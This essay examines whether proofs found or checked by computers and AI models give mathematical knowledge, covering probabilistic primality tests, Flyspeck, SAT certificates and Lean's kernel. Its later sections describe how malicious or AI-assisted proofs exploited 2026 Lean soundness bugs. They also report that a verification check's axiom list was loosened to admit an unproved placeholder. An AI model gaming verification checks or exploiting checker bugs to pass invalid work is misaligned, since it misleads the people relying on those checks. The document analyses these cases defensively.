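Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a network on graphs already known to be four-colourable or not. The network then classifies a fresh set of graphs without a mistake. The mathematician next runs it on the graphs from Appel and Haken's proof, and it classifies every one as four-colourable. This is strong evidence, but it is inductive, like the evidence that a good weather forecaster will be right tomorrow. Duede and Davey deny that it amounts to mathematical knowledge.

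A parallel comes from Burge, who imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can understand. If the genius has always been right, people have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but they still lack the kind of support that Appel and Haken had.

This is hard to reconcile with the case of Sally and Rick. Rick has not seen Sally's proof and might not understand it if he did, so her reasoning is no more transparent to him than the genius's would be. The best way to distinguish the cases is to say that other people can follow Sally's reasoning, whereas nobody can follow the genius's. That would also explain why a number theorist can rely on a geometer, and why mathematicians who cannot read code can rely on a program that others understand. But transparency would then require only that some people in the community can follow a source's reasoning, which is a weaker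 requirement than Duede and Davey's account of Appel and Haken suggests.

The history of the four-colour proof also complicates the contrast between old programs and new ones, because even in the 1970s a program could be somewhat mysterious to the people using it. Appel and Haken recalled that a program they used while looking for their unavoidable list began to surprise them by combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than the ones they would have tried. They could accept this because the program was helping them to search, and they then checked the discharging argument by hand.

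### Adding a checker

Duede and Davey use the same division of labour to answer their own objection. One of their examples is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 members until a system built around a language model found one with 512. The model wrote programs for generating cap sets, another program scored those programs, and the best ones went back to the model as a starting point for more.

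Nobody needs to understand the model to know that the result is correct. For any two lists in the collection, only one third list could break the rule, so checking the result means confirming for each pair that this third list is not in the collection. Duede and Davey say that a human mathematician can easily do this. But 512 lists make 130,816 pairs, which would take about nine 40-hour weeks at ten seconds each. In practice a mathematician would look for a shortcut or write a short program, which would be a small version of the checker that Duede and Davey go on to describe.

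That checker is for formal proofs too long for anyone to read. It is transparent even though the language model that wrote the proof is not. A user could say what the checker is doing, for example confirming that inference 15,435 correctly derives B from A and "if A then B". Duede and Davey conclude that people can know the theorem a priori on the basis of the checker's output. If the model outputs only the claim that it has a proof, there is nothing to check and the evidence remains inductive.

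The central idea is right, because whether a proof is valid does not depend on where it came from. Three qualifications apply.

Duede and Davey rely on Burge's 1998 paper to treat knowledge gained from computer print-outs as a priori, and they do not discuss his later change of mind. If that change applies to print-outs, the knowledge is partly empirical, as it is when a mathematician accepts a theorem from a journal.

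The origin of a proof can also affect how far to trust the checker. On Burge's account, people are entitled to rely on a source only while they have no reason to doubt it. A person who writes a formal proof is normally trying to find a valid argument. An automated search may try millions of candidates and keep whatever the checker accepts, so it is more likely to run into a bug that lets an invalid proof through. A checker that has worked well for human authors for years may therefore need further testing before people use it on the output of such a search.

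The third qualification comes from a later paper by Simon DeDeo and Duede, *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026). They point out that people who write proofs in Lean rely heavily on tactics, automatic commands such as `simp`, and that the steps a tactic produces are often unintelligible. This need not cast doubt on the theorem, since Lean checks those steps too, but it makes it harder to tell whether the formal proof follows the same argument as the informal one. DeDeo and Duede argue that people can believe in such a match only inductively, as evidence builds up.

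### A proof with a known chance of error

In most cases nobody can put a number on the chance that a referee or a program has made a mistake. Probabilistic proofs are an exception. A standard example is the Miller–Rabin test, which determines whether an odd number n is prime:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Choose a number a, called the base, at random from 1 to n − 1.
3. Find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. Square it and take the remainder again, and continue until there are s remainders.
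4. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is n − 1. Otherwise it fails.

A prime always passes the test. If n is prime, then by Fermat's little theorem aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. A single failure therefore proves that n is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers.

For n = 65, n − 1 = 64 = 2⁶ × 1, so there are six remainders and the first is the base itself. Base 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61. None of these is 64 and the first is not 1, so 65 is composite. Base 8 gives 8 and then 64, so 65 passes that round even though it equals 5 × 13. It passes for six of the 64 possible bases: 1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64.

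Michael Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes his primality test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. With k bases chosen independently and at random, the chance that it passes every round is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ. This bound is about one in a million for ten rounds and less than 10⁻³⁰ for 50.

This is the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that has passed is composite. Among odd numbers of about 300 digits, only about one in 345 is prime. If we pick one at random and it passes ten rounds, the bound guarantees only that its chance of being composite is below about one in 3,000. Ten more rounds lower that limit to about one in three billion.

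Mathematicians routinely use such tests, but they do not count a series of passes as a proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason for refusing, meaning no reason connected with knowledge or avoiding error. They accept proofs that leave out steps, proofs so long and complicated that mistakes are likely, and proofs that depend on computers. The objection that a primality test might be wrong applies to all of these proofs, often with more force.

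### Mistakes that human readers missed

Fallis's comparison depends on how reliable human checking is. Granville lists famous mistakes in work by Vladimir Voevodsky, Daniel Biss, Shinichi Mochizuki and, to a lesser extent, Andrew Wiles, and says that the community accepted them for a while.

The cases are not equally damaging. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and refereeing exposed a gap. He and Richard Taylor repaired it before publication, so refereeing largely worked. Biss published a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2003 and acknowledged a serious mistake in it six years later. Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, fits the list less well. A journal published it in 2021, but Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already argued that a central step fails. Mochizuki rejects their criticism, and most specialists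 outside his circle never accepted the proof.

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors. One was in a paper that several groups had studied in seminars and used in their work since 1993. He found it only when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A key lemma was false as stated, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications.

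The other error was in a paper Voevodsky had written with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument that its main result could not be true, but did not identify the faulty step. Voevodsky kept believing the result until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they already know to be correct.

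Granville says that experienced mathematicians expect small errors to be fixable. The lemma supports this, but the paper with Kapranov does not, because its theorem was false and no repair could save it. We cannot estimate from these cases how often refereed proofs are wrong, because people examine famous papers more closely than others and undiscovered errors can't be counted. Still, serious mistakes almost certainly occur in more than one refereed paper in three billion.

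The cases also show why extra readers help less than extra rounds of a primality test. The bound of 4⁻ᵏ shrinks quickly because each round uses a fresh random base. Mathematicians who trust the same author and skip the same standard-looking steps are not independent in this way, so an error that a suspicious reader would have found may survive ten seminars.

### What the reader can check without trusting the author

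Kenny Easwaran accepts much of Fallis's comparison but defends the mathematicians. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), he argues that the proofs they accept have a property, transferability, that probabilistic proofs lack. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion by considering its steps alone, without having to trust the person who wrote it.

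Suppose an author writes that 65 passed four rounds of the test, with bases 8, 18, 47 and 57, so the chance that a composite number would do this is at most one in 256. Readers can repeat the calculations and will find them all correct. But the bound applies only if the author chose the bases at random, and here the author picked bases for which 65 passes. Readers can't tell from the calculations how the bases were chosen. Anyone can see that 65 is 5 × 13, but with a 300-digit number readers would have to take the author's word that the bases were random.

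Readers could choose their own bases and rerun the test. They would then have excellent evidence, but it would come from their own random choices and not from the author's text.

For some primes there is a short proof that avoids the problem. To show that 65,537 is prime, we start with 3 and square it 15 times, taking the remainder on division by 65,537 each time. The result is 65,536, one less than 65,537. The powers of 3 therefore go through every remainder from 1 to 65,536 before they repeat. Multiplying any of these remainders by a suitable power of 3 gives remainder 1, so none of them shares a factor greater than 1 with 65,537, which must therefore be prime. The calculation proves this regardless of how the author chose 3.

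Fallis could correctly reply that transferability does not help the person who ran the original test, since someone who knows that the bases were random already has a very strong reason to believe the result. Easwaran's argument is better as an account of acceptance. A community that builds on published results has good reason to prefer arguments that do not depend on the author's honesty or record-keeping, even when the author is justifiably confident.

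If Easwaran's condition requires one person to consider every step, a long machine proof does not meet it. At ten seconds a line, the 17 million lines reported for the Riemann hypothesis would take one person more than 23 years of full-time work to read. But Easwaran counts proofs partly carried out by computers as transferable, and there is a good case for extending this to formal proofs. Readers can download the file and run a checker they choose, so they do not need to trust the author or know whether a person or a neural network found the proof.

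Readers can consistently accept a computer's help in checking a formal proof and still object to having to rerun a primality test, because the two differ in what readers would examine if they disagreed. If two checkers give different verdicts on a formal proof, people can find the step where the checkers diverge and examine it. With the primality test, every calculation may be correct, and the dispute would be about how the author chose some numbers when running it.

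Whether mathematicians can check a computer-assisted proof for themselves depends largely on what the author releases. If a company announces that its model has proved a theorem but keeps the proof private, outsiders can rely only on the company's word and the model's track record. Releasing the proof solves this problem only if other people have the time and hardware to check it. If the check takes months on hardware that few institutions own, most mathematicians will have to rely on the few colleagues who could run it.

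## How a proof nobody reads can be checked

A short program can check a proof that took years of computing to find. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the first languages for writing formal proofs that a computer could check. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after him, if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check. The software that finds the proof then doesn't need to be small or reliable, because a faulty proof will fail the check.

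Language models are a poor substitute for a program that checks formal proofs. The Ramanujan Challenge, a number theory competition held in July and August 2026, drew 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of informal proofs and over a million lines of code. The organisers' report, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), compares three models with human reviewers. On the code, the models working without extra help agreed with the reviewers 54.2% of the time, a rate that a judge could match by always giving the most common verdict. For a formal proof, by contrast, a reviewer needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement.

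### From the source file to the verdict

Proof assistants apply the idea in two ways. In Edinburgh LCF, a system from the 1970s, theorems were a protected type of data that only the inference rules could create. *50 years of proof assistants* quotes the LCF designers' remark that this meant they did not need to keep whole proofs. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from this design. Lean and Rocq instead build each proof as an object that another program can check later.

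The following Lean theorem says that B holds if A implies B and A holds:

```
theorem apply_rule (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a
```

Lean processes it in four steps:

1. The elaborator reads the source file and fills in details that the author left out. If the author used tactics, it runs them.
2. The elaborator produces a proof term, an expression in a much plainer language. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term `h a` applies the function h to a.
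3. The kernel works out the type of the term. It finds that h needs a proof of A and that a is one, so `h a` is a proof of B.
4. The kernel compares this with the statement of the theorem. The two match, so it adds the theorem to the environment, a store of accepted results that later proofs can cite.

If a faulty tactic had produced `h h`, the kernel would have rejected the term, because the second `h` is a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A is required there.

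The comparison in the last step can take a lot of computation, because the kernel also treats two expressions as equal if calculation turns one into the other. It accepts 2 + 2 = 4 by working out the left-hand side. Large proofs need a huge number of these comparisons, so the kernel has shortcuts, such as storing earlier results and using special code for large numbers. Some of the bugs people found in 2026 were in these shortcuts.

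Belief in a checked theorem depends on its trusted base:

- The logic must be consistent. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes Lean's logic as slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.
- The kernel must apply the rules of that logic correctly.
- The compiler must translate the kernel faithfully into machine code, and the libraries the kernel calls must work.
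- The hardware must run the code without error.
- People must read the formal statement correctly.

Tactics, language models and the author's honesty are not on the list. Even if all of them fail, a false theorem will not pass the check as long as everything on the list works.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges, an arrangement that fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which he had worked out with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

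Like the four-colour proof, Hales's proof reduced an infinite problem to a finite list. Hales showed that any packing denser than the best known ones would have to contain a cluster of spheres that scored higher than theirs on a measure of local density. He represented each possible cluster as a network drawn on the central sphere, and a program listed the several thousand possible networks. Other programs then bounded each network's score and ruled out every cluster that would beat the best known packings.

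Many of these bounds came from solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are problems of finding how large a sum can get when certain other sums have fixed limits. Hales also needed nonlinear inequalities and proved them with interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a guaranteed lower and upper limit for every number instead of a single rounded value.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy for the task. The *Annals* published the theoretical part in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006.

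The figure of 99% reflects how confident the referees felt after checking the parts they could. Unlike the bound for a primality test, it was not calculated. Hales found the verdict unsatisfactory and in 2003 started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished on 10 August 2014 and published an account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, in 2017.

Linear programs suit the de Bruijn criterion well. Suppose x + 2y ≤ 8 and 2x + y ≤ 7, and we want to show that x + y cannot exceed 5. A solver can find the multipliers 1/3 and 1/3 by any method. To check them, we multiply each inequality by 1/3 and add, which gives x + y ≤ 15/3 = 5. The multipliers are a certificate, a record that lets another program confirm the answer without repeating the search. Flyspeck used ordinary solvers to find such multipliers, and the proof assistant HOL Light checked the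 additions, which would not have worked out if a solver had made a mistake.

Checking the non-linear inequalities in HOL Light took much more computing time, about 5,000 processor-hours. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, so even a small checker can need a lot of time.

The Flyspeck team classified the networks in Isabelle, and the resulting statement was translated by hand into HOL Light, where it served as an assumption. A reader therefore has to trust two proof assistants and the translation between them, rather than one kernel. The formal proof also follows a reorganised version of Hales's argument. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, which Hales and five colleagues published in 2010, lists errors in the original. The project gave mathematicians excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it did not show that the referees could have certified the text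 they were given.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is impossible, in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

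The positive half of this result has a short certificate, a list that gives the colour of each number from 1 to 7,824. A simple program can check that each of the 9,465 triples in that range contains both colours.

The negative half needs an argument that covers every colouring. The number 7,825 completes seven new triples, including one with 625 and 7,800 and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If 625 and 7,800 are red and 5,180 and 5,865 are blue, then 7,825 can be neither colour. The theorem is that every successful colouring up to 7,824 contains a red pair and a blue pair that rule out both colours for 7,825 in this way.

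Heule and his colleagues encoded the problem as a logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. They split the search into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. When a solver finds that a formula cannot be true, it can write out a proof, which is a series of new facts that follow from the formula and end in a contradiction.

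One such fact is that 3 and 4 cannot both be red while 12 and 13 are both blue. To check it, a program assumes the opposite and works out what follows. If 3 and 4 are red, the triple 3, 4, 5 forces 5 to be blue. If 12 and 13 are blue, the triple 5, 12, 13 forces 5 to be red. This is a contradiction, so the fact holds and later steps can use it. (The solvers' proof format also allows a slightly stronger kind of step, which can exploit symmetries such as swapping red and blue.)

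The full proof took up almost 200 terabytes. The three mathematicians released a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate from which others could reconstruct it. The compression mainly saves storage, since anyone checking the proof has to regenerate the missing steps.

The program that first checked the proof had not been verified. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp addressed this in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2017). To each new fact in the proof, they added a list of the earlier facts needed to confirm it, so that a checker would not have to search for them. They proved in Coq that a checker for this format accepts only valid proofs, generated a program from the Coq version, and used it to check the whole proof.

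The step from the formula to the theorem about numbers still had to be checked. A verified checker can establish that a formula has no solution, but the formula might leave out a triple or contain a typing error. In a follow-up, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, the same three researchers proved in Coq that any successful colouring would give a solution of the formula. They also proved that simplifying the formula and splitting it into a million cases could not make a solvable formula appear unsolvable. After that, nobody had to trust the solver to accept the theorem.

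### Checking a Lean proof from a stranger

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the system. For an honest attempt, the ordinary kernel check is most of the checking needed, but the author may still have left a gap by writing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the system accepts with a warning.

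Lean can reveal such gaps by tracing every result that a theorem depends on and listing the axioms used. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms, and a `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how the listing worked in a large AI-assisted formalisation. The team introduced an automatic check after a placeholder turned up beneath an important theorem. The check's list of expected axioms was later changed to allow a placeholder, and a separate audit caught the change after fourteen minutes. The listing shows an unproved assumption only if the author declares it as an axiom, so a person has to read the theorem's statement to find any assumption written in as a hypothesis ("if X, then...").

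A malicious file is harder to deal with because Lean tactics are programs that run on the user's computer while Lean processes the file. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a service for checking Lean proofs, gives an example that puts a false theorem directly into the environment with kernel checking switched off. Lean normally treats everything there as already approved by the kernel, so a later proof can cite the false theorem. A program that replays the whole environment through the kernel from a clean start detects the false theorem.

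Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, goes further. The user writes the desired theorem in a trusted file, and the stranger supplies the proof. According to Lean's manual, comparator then does the following:

1. It builds the stranger's proof in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what malicious code can do.
2. It exports the finished proof to a file containing only data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it replays that file through Lean's kernel, another kernel, or both.
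4. It confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

The export matters because data cannot interfere with the checker as a running program can. Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, says the checker is left to decide whether a text file contains a good proof or a bad one. For example, a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from January 2026 used a malformed number to get past SafeVerify, another checking tool, but the trick did not work against comparator (Hanson and GasStationManager, 2026).

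Anyone can write a separate kernel to check the exported files. The official kernel is written in C++, nanoda in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena tests these and other checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In its published results, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, accepted 148 of 150 valid ones and declined to judge the other two. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 16 minutes. Lean4lean also rejected every invalid proof but wrongly rejected seven valid ones. Rejecting every invalid proof is reassuring evidence about known bugs but weaker evidence about unknown ones, because the arena adds tests for bugs after people have found them.

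Lean4lean is written in Lean so that people can eventually prove it correct in Lean. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats that proof as finished and lists it as a reason to trust Lean's official kernel, along with the kernel's small size of about 5,000 lines. This claim is too strong, because the proof that Lean's rules are sound was still unfinished in 2025, and a proof about lean4lean would not cover the official kernel, which is a separate program written in C++.

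### The bugs that people found in 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a false statement. Such a bug is serious because a proof of one contradiction can be used to prove anything. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative formalisation, called these bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". Nobody had reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs.

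Patrick Hulin found one of the faults with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 from Lean (2026), an attacker needed to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator was not vulnerable.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

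The fault lay in how the kernel handled nested definitions. A Lean user can define a tree as a node together with a list of smaller trees, so that one kind of object appears inside another. The kernel replaces such a definition with a simpler auxiliary one. If the original had a parameter it never used, the replacement dropped that parameter, and the kernel never checked the value the user had supplied for it. An invalid expression there led to a contradiction. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

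Nanoda did check the hidden expression, but an unrelated bug in the old version made nanoda accept it. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation that the proof combined the two faults. Someone else had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Comparator did not protect against the invalid expression when it used only the official kernel, because the expression remained after the export.

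Other reports soon followed. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, gave a proof of 0 = 1 that used no axioms, so listing its axioms would not have revealed the problem. The notes for Lean version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five could get past comparator.

Version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The first arose because the kernel, after finding that a equals b and b equals c, also recorded that a equals c. This is harmless in ordinary mathematics, but the kernel's test for equality sometimes fails to recognise expressions that are equal, so its results could depend on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. The second bug caused the kernel to skip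 a safety check when it could not determine whether an expression was a statement or a piece of data. The third was in the software that the kernel runs on. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object, and an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could push the count past its limit and corrupt the object.

| Fault in the official system | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
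| Unchecked parameter in a nested definition | Not affected | Affected |
| Memory of earlier comparisons | Caught both exploits | Not stated in the release notes |
| Skipped check on statements and data | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Overflowing use count | Not affected | Runs on the same underlying software |

Faults also turned up elsewhere in the trusted base. Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer release of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because its developers found that older releases could lead to unsound results in rare cases. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a function for cutting up text, which the security company found while testing a code-review tool built on GPT-5.6. The bug let Lean mark an absurd proof as correct, although the kernel's rules were not at fault.

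These discoveries give little reason to doubt theorems already formalised in good faith. The three exploits OpenAI reported all needed a deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz bug could arise only when a program sent a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the checks that apply to ordinary source code. A mathematician who writes a proof in the usual way is very unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident. An automated search or a person trying to win a prize is more likely to find one.

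Most of these faults came to light because strong AI models had become available to look for them, so their discovery doesn't show that Lean's kernel became less reliable. Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, including Isabelle, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. A system in which nobody has recently found a bug may just have been tested less.

### What a second checker adds

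Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will accept the same invalid proof with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that the two checkers share a tenth of their faults. An invalid proof triggers a shared fault with probability 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000, and then both checkers accept it. The chance that it triggers a separate fault in each is less than one in a million, so the pair accepts about one invalid proof in 10,000. The second checker makes the result ten times safer instead of a thousand times, and a third checker with the same shared faults would add almost nothing.

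A tenth may be optimistic, since nanoda shared one of the four faults in the table. If a quarter of all faults were shared, the pair would fail about once in 4,000 cases, though four faults are far too few for a reliable estimate. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel. Checkers can share faults this way even when they are written in different programming languages.

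Choosing checkers with different histories helps more. Nanoda shared the bug involving statements and data but not the Collatz bug, while lean4lean seems to have shared only the Collatz bug. Running current versions of all three kernels would probably have stopped an exploit of any single fault in the table.

The calculation assumes that invalid proofs arrive at random, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. That assumption fails when someone designs a proof to fool both checkers. Kumar's Collatz proof did this using two separate faults, so the low chance of hitting both by accident was irrelevant. A second kernel still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a usable bug in each program at the same time. How much harder depends on how quickly people find and fix bugs, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Lean's developers advise anyone who handles malicious proofs to also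 keep the external checker up to date.

### Who checks the checker?

If we believe a theorem because a kernel accepted its proof, we need a reason to trust the kernel. If the reason is that another program verified it, we need a reason to trust that program, and so on. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three responses: running an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check.

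Even a kernel that has been proved correct requires some trust. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A complete proof that a kernel never accepts a contradiction must therefore assume something that the kernel's own logic cannot prove. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to verify a checker for Coq's core. They had to assume that calculations in Coq's logic always finish, which is strong enough to imply consistency. Their work is still valuable because it rules out programming errors of the kind that affected Lean in 2026. Trust in the logic itself has to rest on other grounds, such as decades of use without a contradiction.

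For some theorems, a valid proof guarantees truth as long as the underlying theory is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, can be checked for any given even number by a finite calculation. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and the theory could prove this by carrying out the calculation. A theory that also proved the conjecture would then contradict itself, so if a consistent theory proves the conjecture, it must be true. Statements with a more complicated structure require the stronger assumption that the theory proves only true statements of that kind.

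Robert Pollack gave the best-known reply to the regress in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998). He imagined being handed a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was far too long to read, and asked how it could lead anyone to believe the theorem. He assumed that belief requires some personal experience of understanding. His solution was to ask separately whether the file contains a derivation in the stated logic and whether the formal theorem means what its author claims.

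Someone who doubts the derivation does not have to trust the proof assistant that produced the file. The rules of the logic are short, and so is a simple program that applies them. The doubter can write such a program, or study an existing one as carefully as a proof in a journal, and then run it on the file. The chain of programs checking other programs can therefore end with one that a person can read and understand. For this to work, the proof must be available in a form that other programs can examine. The size of the checker also matters much more than the size of the proof, because a person has to read only the checker.

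Pollack admitted that the reply does not fully succeed. Someone who reads a checker and runs it also needs to know that the computer ran the program correctly. This is knowledge about the physical world, and he thought informal mathematics did not depend on any such knowledge. But Detlefsen and Luker's point about calculations on paper applies here too, so checking by hand and checking by computer differ only in degree, and for long proofs the computer is probably more reliable.

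The Collatz bug raises a more practical difficulty, because it survived in an official kernel small enough for experts to read. Whoever adapted the faulty part for lean4lean must have read it closely, and still missed the mistake. Reading a few thousand lines of optimised code doesn't guarantee finding the errors in it. Pollack's argument works better for a checker of a few hundred lines with no optimisations for speed. Such a program might take weeks to check a proof that nanoda checks in minutes, but that would be reasonable for a theorem that many others will depend on.

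## Whether the formal proof proves what was claimed

A kernel that accepts a formal proof confirms only the formal statement in the file. Someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what its author meant. The mismatch in the even-number theorem was harmless, but other mismatches leave the intended theorem unproved.

A formalisation can differ from the published mathematics in its statement or in its proof. If the formal statement does not faithfully express the claimed theorem, Lean has checked a different theorem. If the statement is faithful but the formal proof uses a different argument, the theorem holds, but the check does not show that the published informal argument is correct.

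### True theorems that say nothing

Suppose an author wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers whose half is odd, such as 6, 10 and 14. These numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 4, but the author types 1:

```
theorem goldbach_half (n : Nat) (big : n > 4)
    (is_even : n % 2 = 0) (half_odd : n % 4 = 1) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

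The symbol `%` gives the remainder, and the last two lines are the entire proof. `exfalso` changes the goal to deriving a contradiction from the assumptions, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, derives one, because no even number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true of every number that meets its assumptions only because no number does.

The proof has no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms, so a list of its axioms would look normal. The label `half_odd` makes the error harder to see, because it describes what the author meant to write. A better test is to look for one number that satisfies all the assumptions. This search fails with the error in place, but 6 works once the error is corrected.

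DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt in Isabelle to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about primes. The formal proof followed the informal one, but the definition of "prime" was so strict that no number satisfied it.

A definition can also fail because Lean's library gives functions default values where they would otherwise be undefined. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such n, since every natural number is itself plus 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A formalisation can therefore use this function to define n, set r = 1/(n + 1), and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The proof is then about r = 1, even though the informal definition gives r no value.

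The three mathematicians also prove that no program can always tell whether a definition of this kind actually defines an object, even if the program could solve the halting problem, the standard example of a question no program can answer in every case. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but most papers prove that the objects they define exist, and a translator can include that proof.

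Far more ordinary failures are common enough to matter. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote comments from Lean users who looked at the files. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results Lean's library already contained. These comments come from an online discussion about individual books, not a systematic audit of all 26, but they still count against Meta's method of checking fidelity, which relied mainly on other AI systems.

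### How people catch a wrong statement

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a checklist for anyone who claims a formal proof. The author should supply a complete project that others can build, make sure the build includes the file with the main theorem, and list the axioms. These steps catch missing proofs and added assumptions, but an author could still pass them by defining a complicated statement, calling it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and proving it, or by redefining the natural numbers so that a trivial claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

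Comparing the theorem with a reference statement catches these tricks, and the tool comparator does this automatically. Someone still has to write the reference correctly, but if the writer is not the person or model looking for the proof, nobody can quietly adjust the statement to suit what turned out to be provable. Mathlib's maintainers have already checked its statements of some famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

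Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* provides a reference statement in Lean of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It labels many of the conditions with their numbers in the official description, so a reader can compare the two documents side by side.

The reader also has to watch for default values. The file defines the divergence of a flow, which measures whether fluid is spreading out from a point or collecting there. An incompressible fluid has divergence 0 everywhere. Lean also returns 0 where a flow is too rough to have a derivative, so a very rough flow would count as incompressible. The definition of a solution prevents this by separately requiring the velocity to be smooth.

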